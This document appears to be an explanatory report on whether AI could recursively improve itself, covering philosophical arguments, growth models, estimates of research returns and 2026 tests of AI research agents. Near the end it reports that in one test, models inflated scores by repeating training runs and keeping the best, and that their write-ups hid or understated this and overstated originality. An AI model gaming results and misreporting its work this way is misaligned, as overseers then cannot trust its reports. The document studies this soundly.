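The link between G and H can be quite loose. A system that is brilliant at programming AI might be able to build one that is good at biology, even if it is poor at biology itself. But the link has to exist for each ability separately, and Chalmers thinks it is more likely to exist for scientific ability than for happiness. On this version of the argument, AI could become vastly superhuman at some things and stay ordinary at others, in which case it would not be a superintelligence in the full sense.

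More fundamentally, Chollet denied that any intelligence is general. In a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, he cited the no-free-lunch theorem, under which no method beats chance across all possible problems, and argued that human intelligence is specialised in the problem of being human. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute answered the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

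Yudkowsky's answer is that the real world contains patterns, and some methods find many more of them than others. He compares ways of predicting a coin. Someone who always gives heads a 73% chance does well with only one kind of coin. Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary head and one imaginary tail to the flips so far and predicts from the totals, works for a coin with any bias. After four heads and no tails, it gives tails a 1 in 6 chance. A person can also notice that a sequence repeats heads, tails, tails, a pattern Laplace's rule cannot detect. Each predictor handles more situations than the last, though none is good at everything. This comparison gives meaning to "more general than a human", but it does not provide a scale for measuring a 10% difference.

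The lack of a scale for intelligence remains a difficulty. Chalmers concedes that if his argument works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. For example, a score that rises from 100 to 11,700 over fifty generations only roughly doubles on a base-10 logarithmic scale, from 2 to about 4.07.

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. Transistor counts on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites research in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction.

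For chess and Go, however, the measure was the Elo rating, which is logarithmic. A 400-point lead over an opponent means winning odds of about 10 to 1, and an 800-point lead means about 100 to 1. Steady growth in rating is therefore exponential growth in the odds of winning, and neither description is more correct than the other. The useful measure for Chalmers's argument is how much better a system has become at AI research, which neither transistor counts nor chess ratings provide.

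### Does a more intelligent system design better ones?

Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. Turing was only somewhat better at design, yet he designed a computer, while the average person would have designed nothing of importance.

Thorstad has two good objections to this. First, the example comes from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, so it doesn't show what happens after many rounds of improvement. Second, intelligence is not the same as skill at design, and many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but could not have done his work. Besides, the machines Turing designed could not design anything, so there was no second generation.

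The version with G answers the second objection, because G can be skill at AI research from the start. The first objection still applies, and the thesis becomes an empirical claim about one skill, which nobody can settle by thinking about intelligence in general.

The form of the argument proves little, as an audience member in Berkeley showed with an example that Chalmers retells. A "superteacher" is a teacher who is better than every existing one. Training teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, who could train better ones still, and the result would be a "teaching explosion", which nobody expects. Chalmers points out that a teacher who is 10% better doesn't necessarily produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and that the capacity of the human brain eventually sets a limit.

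Human teachers can't change the kind of brain their pupils start with, but an AI that does research can change its successor's design and give it more computing power. This removes one cause of diminishing returns, though it does not show that each AI passes on all of its research skill to the next.

Part of that skill is research taste, the judgement of which problems are worth working on. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) reports that sceptics base their position partly on the claim that research taste would be among the most likely drivers of a takeoff and that current systems lack it. It also notes that none of the sceptical results limits what AI could achieve by improving itself within bounds while people direct the research.

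### Do good ideas get harder to find?

Thorstad's most important objection is that research gets harder once the easy discoveries have been made. He compares it to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of pharmaceutical research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, but in the 2000s the same amount led to less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Research productivity in computer chips fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

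Thorstad thinks replacing human researchers with AI would not solve this, because the problem itself is hard, no matter who works on it. A small decline per generation also adds up to a large one over many generations, as the middle column of the table shows.

Yet chips kept improving at roughly the old pace throughout those decades, because companies put far more labour and capital into the research. In recursive self-improvement, better AI would supply much of the extra labour, so falling research productivity doesn't stop the process by itself. The outcome depends on whether AI adds research effort faster than the problems get harder, which has to be assessed with growth equations and measured returns. Thorstad is right that defenders have to show that AI would add effort this quickly rather than assume it.

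He adds that a single bottleneck can slow the whole process. If nine-tenths of the steps in an algorithm become instantaneous and the rest stay as slow as before, the algorithm runs only ten times faster. Yudkowsky had accepted a similar point in 2017. He guessed that researchers who thought a thousand times faster, but had to wait for their experiments, might speed up AI progress only fiftyfold, which would still be an enormous change.

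Thorstad also demands extraordinary evidence that rapid growth will last long enough to produce superintelligence. A famous 1960 model extrapolated the growth of the world's population and predicted that it would become infinite in 2026. The population is about 8 billion, and its growth is slowing.

The amount of evidence needed depends on how much growth is predicted. Thorstad disputes the prediction that a sustained acceleration will make AI orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In *Rebooting the Singularity*, a response to recent sceptics including Thorstad, Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. They consider the weak version nearly as worrying for AI safety and much easier to defend. They also use machine learning data and a mathematical model to argue that the strong version's assumptions about growth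 are plausible.

A reader of their paper questioned its assumption that research effort rises in proportion to the number of AI researchers. The reader argued that copies of a model have the same training and the same blind spots, so a company made up only of copies would be a "literal groupthink factory". Kirk-Giannini replied with the example of copying Ava, a talented engineer. The copies would start out identical, but they could work on different tasks, retrain and come up with new ideas. A company that keeps hiring, by contrast, has to accept less and less talented people. The reader agreed that the first few Avas would add a lot but doubted that the next thousand would. Both could be right, since the first copies may well be worth more than new employees and the last ones much less.

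### Can a mind improve apart from its culture?

Chollet also argued that intelligence develops only in a suitable body, environment and culture. Children who grow up without human company do not acquire language, and a gifted person 10,000 years ago had no chance to become a scientist. On this view, most human ability is in books, tools and institutions, so improving the brain alone would help as little as speeding up one conveyor belt in a factory. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) similarly distinguishes an individual's intelligence from "techne", the wider ability to solve problems, for example with technology.

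Chalmers had already answered commentators who stressed culture and embodiment. He wrote that if intelligence requires them, developers can provide them, for example by giving an AI a robotic body or surrounding it with other intelligent systems. Language models have since strengthened this reply. They learn from a large part of what people have written and can use tools through the software around them, so they hardly resemble a brain in isolation.

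Yudkowsky's main reply is that Chollet's argument would rule out advances that have already happened. Chimpanzees also depend on their environment, yet humans became far more capable than chimpanzees. He also points to AlphaGo Zero, which was given no records of human games and surpassed centuries of human Go after three days of playing against itself. This is a counterexample to the claim that a system must absorb a culture to outdo it. But in Go, a computer can play millions of games and determine the winner of each immediately. Feedback in AI research is slower and less certain, since testing an idea can mean training a large model.

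Chollet's strongest point is that civilisation develops AI through the work of countless people over generations. No individual has ever built an AI equal to a person, and Chollet concludes that a superhuman AI could no more build its own superior than any one of us could. This exposes a weak step in Chalmers's argument, which begins with a system more intelligent than its creator. If the creator is a company of several thousand people with all their tools, a system can be more intelligent than any human and still be a worse designer than the company.

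Yudkowsky replies that people's abilities combine poorly in groups. The chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of opponents who coordinated online under the guidance of four chess masters. A system that thought faster, or shared information better than people can by talking, might therefore outperform a group without matching its members' combined brainpower. By the same reasoning, however, thousands of AI copies might accomplish much less than their number suggests, unless they cooperate better than people do.

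More recently, Chollet has argued that intelligence has a natural ceiling. Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* quotes him as calling intelligence a "conversion ratio", so that increasing it is like making a ball rounder, and eventually the ball is so close to a perfect sphere that little improvement is left. This would be a reason to expect gains like those in the right-hand column of the table. Towell agrees that intelligence is not a single number like height but thinks most of the argument is wrong. Chalmers thought it would be extremely surprising if evolution had come close to the limit of intelligence.

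Even if it had, he added, AI could still surpass humans through speed and numbers. He imagined a being that could achieve in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. Such a being might be no wiser than they were, but it would get far more done than any human. How far speed and numbers could take AI depends on how fast its copies run, how many there are and how much of their work has to wait for physical processes.

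## When would improvements compound, and when would they fade?

Progress compounds if AI adds research labour faster than new ideas get harder to find, and fades if AI adds it more slowly. Better software adds labour because it lets the same chips do more research.

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate this with an imaginary AI that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the efficiency of its software, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, progress slows down, because two AIs need three months to write six papers and four AIs need four and a half months to write 18. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.125 months and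 so on. These times add up to 8 months, at which point progress in the model becomes infinite. Progress neither speeds up nor slows down if each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the one before.

### The growth model

Most models of this process start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe technological progress:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

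- A is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research work it does per unit of computation. dA/dt is the speed at which A rises.
- L is the amount of research labour, and δ (delta) is a constant.
- λ (lambda) shows how much extra labour helps. It is usually below 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's effort. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress about 1.52 times as fast.
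- β (beta) shows how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, then once software has become twice as efficient, the same researchers achieve only 0.71 times their previous percentage growth.

With a fixed number of human researchers, percentage growth slows for any β above zero. Automation changes this because software then supplies the labour. If C is the amount of computation available for running AI researchers, research labour is C × A. Putting this in place of L and dividing by A gives

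percentage growth of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ − β)

Growth now speeds up as software improves if λ is larger than β, and slows down if it is smaller. Researchers usually express this as a ratio, the returns to research:

r = λ ÷ β

When research effort and software both grow steadily, r is also the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential, with a constant doubling time.

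Here r always means λ ÷ β, but in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* the philosopher Toby Ord uses r for 1 + λ − β, the power of A in the equation for dA/dt after automation. Both quantities equal 1 when λ = β, but they usually differ elsewhere. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, for example, λ ÷ β is 1.2 and Ord's quantity is 1.1.

Suppose that λ is 0.6, β is 0.5, and the first doubling after automation takes 30 days. Doubling the software doubles the labour, which multiplies the growth rate by 1.52, while the greater difficulty multiplies it by 0.71. Together they multiply it by 1.07, so the next doubling takes only 0.93 times as long. If this continues, the total time for all the doublings is

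30 ÷ (1 − 0.933) = about 448 days,

and the model reaches infinity on that date. If λ is 0.4 instead, the extra labour multiplies growth by only 1.32. Each doubling then takes 1.07 times as long as the last, and progress slows for ever.

| Gain in software efficiency | λ = 0.6 (r = 1.2) | λ = 0.5 (r = 1) | λ = 0.4 (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| About a thousandfold (10 doublings) | 224 days | 300 days | 418 days |
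| About a millionfold (20 doublings) | 336 days | 600 days | 1,254 days |
| About a billionfold (30 doublings) | 392 days | 900 days | 2,926 days |
| Infinite | 448 days | Never | Never |

Fading progress can still be fast. In the right-hand column, software becomes a thousand times as efficient in about 14 months, although each doubling takes longer than the one before. Speed also depends on more than r. With λ = 1 and β = 0.83, r is again 1.2, but the model reaches infinity after about 275 days instead of 448.

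Infinite efficiency is impossible, and Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects it. Under these models, progress would keep accelerating until it met a limit that the equation leaves out. The models also describe growth in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence. Ord considers this a lower bound of sorts, since an AI could also use its research time to make its successors more intelligent.

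### Estimating r from past research

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the research, by measuring what human research has achieved. If software and research effort have both grown steadily, r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. For computer algorithms, Eth and Davidson use a median efficiency improvement of 28% a year. The number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year over several decades. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of 4, an estimate that Eth and Davidson advise readers to treat with great caution.

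Their most relevant data come from image recognition, where Epoch AI found that efficiency doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Using the number of researchers in the field as a measure of effort, Epoch estimated r at 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates in other areas were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for finding the best allocation of resources), 1.6 for how efficiently reinforcement learning uses data, and 3.5 for programs that solve a type of logic problem.

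Eth and Davidson then adjust these figures upwards, because the data mostly leave out gains from fine-tuning and better harnesses and don't count new abilities at all. Each omission might double r, so they guess that r is between 1 and 4. Adjusting upwards is reasonable, but nobody has measured how large the adjustments should be.

Even an r of 4 would be modest compared with computer chips, for which Davidson earlier estimated an r between 5 and 7. Chips are one of Thorstad's main examples of falling research productivity, so research can get much harder while r stays well above 1.

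*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares a new estimate with several others, including one by Davidson and Thomas Houlden and two by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

| Estimate | Evidence | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden (2025) | Image recognition | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
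| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Tadepalli (2026) | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

All four central values are above 1, but only one range excludes values below 1. Most of this evidence also concerns training efficiency, while the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on inference efficiency. Tadepalli's estimate comes closest to measuring inference efficiency. It relies mainly on how quickly the computation needed for a fixed score on graduate-level science questions has fallen, but the data cover few models over a short period.

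### When AI does only part of the research

The condition that r must exceed 1 assumes AI does all the research. As long as people still do much of it, better software adds less research labour, so the feedback is weaker. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate how strong the feedback would have to be for progress to accelerate without more people or chips. They put r at about 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. On these assumptions, progress would accelerate only if each extra point on the index made AI research about 15% more productive.

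The actual gain was probably less than 15% per point. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. In spring 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that using Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, whereas 15% per point would have meant a ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is too high, so they conclude that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain itself. They also think each point now adds more than earlier points did, so the average over those 16 points may understate the feedback today.

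Tadepalli objects to a different assumption, that enough copies of a weak AI can do the work of a strong one. By that logic, enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore separates efficiency, the amount of work an AI does per unit of computation on tasks it can already do, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all.

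For progress to keep accelerating, AI's efficiency and capability both have to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its tasks almost instantly, but the tasks left to people hold up progress. If only capability improves, a company has to spread the same chips over more tasks. Tadepalli calculates a separate return for each, and both returns must exceed 1 for the acceleration to continue. This can happen even if AI never automates every task, provided the share left to people shrinks fast enough.

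The return for efficiency is the 1.07 in the table. The return for capability is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. To estimate it, Tadepalli combined the growth of METR's time horizons with the lengths of METR's tasks and assumed that research tasks follow the same pattern. Under that assumption, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that people still do. This estimate may be too optimistic, because most of METR's tasks involve software and have a clear goal, unlike choosing a research direction.

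Tadepalli then drew each input at random from its plausible range, 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, since the result depends on the choice of ranges. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the draws, which is more informative. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest growth in efficiency produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fastest fifth. Better data on efficiency would therefore do more to settle the question than anything else in the model.

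### Can AI labour make up for a lack of chips?

Past software gains came in years when the supply of computation was also growing fast. Most estimates of r attribute these gains entirely to researchers, but AI research also needs computation for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computation OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. If AI labour cannot replace experiments, a company with a million automated researchers might have too few chips to keep most of them busy.

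Suppose the growth model counts labour and experiments equally, so that research effort is the square root of labour times the square root of the number of experiments. If the number of experiments is fixed, doubling the AI labour multiplies research effort by only 1.41. Progress then accelerates only if r exceeds 2, which is higher than every central estimate in the table above. But if the better software that doubles AI labour also halves the compute each experiment needs, the number of experiments doubles too, and r only has to exceed 1.

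Eth and Davidson's main reply is that a given experiment needs less computation over time. If researchers could train a model like GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments of that size. Researchers can also use small experiments to predict the results of large ones, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth as much computation. Abundant AI labour could also find errors before a run starts, choose more informative tests and stop a run as soon as the result is clear. It could concentrate on improving harnesses and prompts, which takes little computation.

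Some evidence counts against the first part of this reply. Cunningham and colleagues discuss an estimate by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that better algorithms have raised pretraining efficiency by about 2.5 times a year at the largest scales but only 1.5 times a year at small ones. In other words, some of the best new methods work well only with a lot of computation. Researchers with fixed hardware might run out of methods that suit it, and small experiments might fail to identify the methods that work best in large models. Cunningham and colleagues also describe an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping until the supply of computation catches up.

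They also suggest a less worrying interpretation. Companies expected to have more chips each year, so they had good reason to look for methods that suited larger models. If the supply of chips stopped growing, companies would look for different methods and might find them.

How well labour can replace experiments remains unknown. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate it from changes in the relative prices of the two, but their results were inconclusive. Eth and Davidson lower their guess for r to between 0.5 and 2 if hardware stays fixed. Tadepalli's model leaves out the computation needed for experiments and training, so its 49% figure does not reflect this objection. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that training data could be another constraint. The case that progress would accelerate with fixed hardware is therefore weaker than the central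 estimates of r suggest, although a fairly modest fall in the cost of experiments could restore it.

### Waiting for the next model

The other main objection is that training takes time, often months for the most powerful models. Even if an AI researcher discovers a better method in an afternoon, it may not benefit until its successor has finished training.

Eth and Davidson reply that some improvements need no long training run. Developers can improve the harness, fine-tune an existing model or modify parts of it. They can also choose shorter runs, and they would have a strong reason to do so if progress were rapid, because a model that took months to train would be out of date before it was finished. If researchers made training 30 times as efficient, developers could use a threefold gain to cut a two-month run to 20 days and the remaining tenfold gain to train a more capable model.

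They conclude that retraining would probably delay an explosion but not prevent it. In their model, this requires each training run to be somewhat shorter than the last, so that training times eventually approach zero. Ord showed in August 2026 that this condition also determines whether growth could head towards infinity.

### Why infinity needs ever-shorter generations

The growth equation treats progress as continuous, as if every small gain immediately helped produce the next. In practice, AI improves in steps. A system helps build a better one, which must be ready before it can help build the next. Ord calls the time each step takes the generation time.

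Capability is still finite after any finite number of finite gains, however large. To reach infinite capability by a certain date, AI would have to pass through infinitely many generations before then. This is possible only if generation times shrink so quickly that they add up to a finite time.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years and that AI researchers running on those computers take over the work of improving them. After the first doubling, the researchers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year. The one after that takes half a year, and so on:

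2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years

In the example, computers would be infinitely fast after four years. The example leaves out the rising cost of chip research and the time factories need to produce each new generation of chips.

Now suppose that no generation can take less than three months. The first four doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and 3 months, and the fifth takes another 3 months. After four years, computers are 32 times as fast as at the start, and their speed then rises 16-fold a year. That growth would be far faster than any in the history of computing, but it is exponential, so speed never reaches infinity.

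Infinitely many generations can fit into a finite period only if generation times shrink toward zero fast enough. If the first generation takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, they all fit into two years. But if the times are 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total eventually exceeds any number of years, so only finitely many generations fit into any finite period.

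The size of each gain matters much less. In the two-year series, capability would reach infinity even if every generation added the same amount. The gains could even shrink, as long as their total would grow without limit. In the slower series, no gain is large enough to compensate for the slower pace.

### Explosive growth that never blows up

Growth can therefore be faster than any exponential without ever reaching infinity. Suppose that each generation takes three months and squares the capability of the one before, starting from 2:

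2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536

Suppose each generation of AI takes three months, and capability doubles once in the first generation, twice in the second, four times in the third and eight times in the fourth. The average doubling time falls towards zero, but capability is still finite on every date. In the continuous equation, growth faster than exponential always makes capability infinite by a finite date, because the equation raises capability to a fixed power. Ord shows that this result depends on the form of the equation. When improvement comes in steps, one should normally expect capability to grow without becoming infinite on any date.

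Each generation of improvement probably takes some minimum time, which varies greatly by type. According to Ord, an AI might redesign its harness in seconds, while better pretraining takes months and a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking technology could take decades. The fastest loops are likely to run out of useful changes if the underlying model stays the same.

If each generation improves capability by a constant percentage, Ord expects growth to go through four phases. At first it is exponential, at a pace set by human research. The growth rate then rises as AI takes over more of the work and shortens each generation. Once generations can get no shorter, growth is exponential again, but much faster than at first. Finally, it levels off as it approaches some limit, which could be well below the greatest possible intelligence.

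None of this rules out superintelligence, which requires a large but finite gain. Ord points out that AI could become dangerous even if it only made research ten times as fast, since each year would then bring as much progress as human researchers make in a decade. The outcome depends on how far AI improves before it levels off.

### What measurements can and cannot settle

Suppose that a measure of capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the monthly rate kept rising by ten percentage points each month, capability would be about 1,300 times its starting level after a year and about 3 trillion times after two years, using Ord's continuous approximation, but it would never become infinite. Under the usual equation, the same first three months would look like the beginning of a rise to infinity.

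Generation times are no easier to interpret. A company whose last two generations took 12 months and 6 months could be following either of the series above. The next generation would take 4 months in the series that never blows up and 3 months in the series that does. A delayed product launch could easily account for that one-month difference. Even perfect data could not show whether a blow-up will happen, because that depends on every future generation, and a trend that has held so far can change.

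The same applies to r. A value above 1 over some period is evidence that progress will accelerate, and a value below 1 is evidence that it will slow, but r can change as research uses up easy ideas or opens new fields. The true value may also be close to 1, and present estimates are too imprecise to show whether it is above or below. Ord suggests tracking how r changes and how short generations can get, and thinks it may be a good idea to require leading companies to report their generation times.

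The choice of measure can also create a false alarm. METR's time horizon could become infinite if a model stopped making mistakes on the kinds of tasks METR uses, but that model might still be poor at learning from experience or inventing new ideas.

### Feedback between companies and industries

The calculations so far cover a single loop in software research. Two other models published in 2026 show that improvements can compound across several loops even if they would fade in each loop alone.

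Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, uses a ratio similar to the reproduction number of an epidemic. It divides the research productivity that an improvement adds by the productivity lost because further progress has become harder. Suppose an improvement could make later research 5% more productive, but only 60% of this benefit survives testing and reaches the next system. The actual gain is then 3%. If the greater difficulty lowers productivity by 4%, the ratio is 0.75, and the effect fades over successive generations. If it lowers productivity by 2%, the ratio is 1.5, and the effect grows. In the simple growth model, where AI does all the research and all of the benefit reaches the next system, this ratio equals r.

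The ratio does not depend on how fast AI is improving. A company that doubles its budget may progress faster without changing the ratio, so rapid progress alone is not evidence of self-amplification. The ratio can also rise above 1 before anyone notices an acceleration. Burtsev also finds that, however much research a company does, the effect of an improvement can multiply by at most the ratio in each development cycle. With a ratio of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, the effect can grow at most 2.25-fold in a year. The ratio falls again as the remaining ideas get harder to find, so a period of self-amplification can end by itself unless a major discovery opens up new ideas.

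Exchange between companies can push the ratio r above 1. Suppose that at each of two similar companies, a unit of improvement leads to 0.8 further units at the same company. Alone, each would see its gains fade. But if each unit also leads to 0.3 units at the other company, through published research, shared tools or staff who change jobs, then a unit of improvement at both leads to 1.1 further units at each, and the gains compound. An estimate of r for one company could therefore miss an acceleration across the industry.

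Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, apply similar reasoning to different fields of research. Better software can help engineers design better chips, and better chips can run more AI researchers. A larger economy can also pay for more research and more chips. Growth becomes faster than exponential if these technological and economic loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. An r below 1 in software is therefore not enough to show that progress will fade. The objection about experiments is also weaker, because the supply of computation can grow.

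In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, AI automates all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors, and output reaches infinity within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent this if AI takes over further tasks fast enough. But Ord's argument also applies here, because the wider loops have minimum generation times, some of them long. A company can change its software in a day, but it needs years to build a chip factory or a power station. The wider loops make continued acceleration more likely, but they make it less likely that the whole process would be over in a few months.

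## How much AI research can AI systems do now?

AI agents can now do nearly all the engineering in some AI research projects. But in two tests published in 2026, they could not match specialists at inventing a training method or answering an open research question. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four activities: coming up with ideas and choosing among them, designing experiments (including writing the code), running experiments, and analysing results. How much AI speeds up AI research overall depends heavily on the parts it does badly.

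### Writing code and running experiments

By early 2026, AI was generating 50% of the new code at Google, according to company figures that Chan and colleagues cite. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that some of the strongest engineers he had ever met were handing over almost all their coding to AI. Engineers also increasingly let AI write tests and check code, according to Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026).

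These shares do not show how much work AI saves. A generated line may replace one that an engineer would have typed in seconds, and someone still has to decide what the program should do.

OpenAI also tracks how much its researchers use agents. Fortune (2026) reported that in mid-August 2026, the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. In June, the agents' total effort was still below that of the human staff, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Researchers at the 90th percentile now use more than $7,000 worth of AI output a day at public prices. Agent use is growing rapidly, but these figures measure only input, so an agent that spends a day on a useless idea counts as much as one that finds a better training method.

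AI can also run experiments without supervision if a computer can score the results. *From Paper-to-Agent to AI Scientist* describes autoresearch, a small program that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026. An agent edits the training code of a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, and measures how well the model predicts text it has not seen. The agent keeps the change only if the score improves, then plans the next experiment. It runs about 100 experiments a night. A person writes the instructions and sets the data and the measure in advance. The five-minute limit makes the results comparable, but it favours changes that help early in training, and these may not help a large model that trains for months.

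Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve applies a similar method to Google's own systems. A language model proposes changes to a program, automatic tests score them, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes. In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had found a better way to assign jobs to machines, which freed 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide. It also made an operation used in training Gemini models 23% faster. This cut Gemini's training time by only 1%, because the operation accounted for about a twentieth of that time. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so this is a case of AI speeding up the training of its successors.

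In July, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train Luna, a smaller model, saving its researchers several weeks. Helping to post-train a model is a larger task than speeding up one operation, but Luna is weaker than Sol, so this is not a case of a model building one better than itself.

### Inventing a training method

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether AI agents could find a new research idea as well as carry it out. It asked two models to invent a post-training method and compared the results with one recently invented by humans, which neither model had seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*).

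The human invention, a method called SDPO, comes from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model that writes a faulty program gets only a score showing that it failed, not which part was wrong, though there is often an error message that explains the failure. SDPO gives the model its attempt along with the error message, then trains it towards what it would have written with that message available. This provides guidance on each part of the answer instead of a single score.

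Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong existing method to beat. Each agent had 3,000 hours of processor time, worth thousands of dollars, and no internet access. The agents had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments, interpret the results and decide when to stop.

On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over the existing method. But Sol's method made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared scores after similar training times and left out gains from breaking the task's rules, the figure fell to 15%. Even this small gain seems to have come from methods that were already known. Fable 5's method did not improve performance, although its write-up reported an improvement.

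Both models inflated their results by repeating almost identical training runs and keeping the best. Scores vary by chance between runs, so keeping the best makes even a useless method look good. If the typical variation is one point, for example, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. The models' reasoning showed that both knew this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only briefly, and Sol's did not mention its own. Both write-ups also presented the methods as more original than they were. Owen and Bye point out that such reports reduce the value of research done by AI, because a person has to check all of it.

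Newer models, released before Epoch AI had finished its analysis, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training and so no longer had to invent anything. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without saying so in its write-up. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several unsuccessful experiments. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result, so part of the difficulty is carrying out a good idea.

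The test covers a single invention, and Epoch AI chose one that had worked. Many human researchers with the same budget would also fail to match a successful paper. The test is good evidence that these models could not reliably replace a research team, but it had no human comparison group, so it does not show how they compare with a typical researcher. Owen and Bye think recent models did far better than models from a year earlier would have.

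### Answering an open research question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions that have no automatic score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, so that the agent could not look up the answers, and asked it to write its own paper on each. Some of the original authors, who had spent months on the same problem, then graded the agent's paper as they would a submission to a leading conference.

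Claude Opus 4.8, running as an agent in a general-purpose harness called OpenClaw, worked on two research questions. The first was how the personalities a language model can adopt are structured and how far developers can control them. The second was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is receiving data unlike the data it was designed for. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, a separate budget for processors, full internet access, and several AI tools for reviewing drafts.

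The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Kirgis and colleagues stepped in only to fix a bug in OpenClaw, extend the deadline by a day and ask for more readable drafts. Most of the collaborators they had surveyed beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix, but that did not happen.

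The examiners nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One wrote that the "experiments and methodological choices were bizarre, and hard to understand". The other objected that the agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed.

The agents' initial ideas were reasonable and similar to those the human authors had started with. The agents then tested them on small or artificial datasets and abandoned them too soon. In the study of personalities, the agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, although they could see the balance and had instructions to use it.

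The agents also made poor use of criticism. Their own AI reviewer rejected every draft over about fifteen rounds of revision and raised many of the faults that the human examiners later found. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, but they needed to replace the experiments. Because both papers were bad, Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the reviewer recognises good research or rejects everything, so it is unclear whether such a reviewer could help train better research agents.

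Unlike the models in Epoch AI's test, these agents did not inflate their results. They started with attractive claims but dropped them when the evidence contradicted them. Epoch AI's agents may have behaved differently because they had a number to beat, but two studies that used different models are not enough to establish this.

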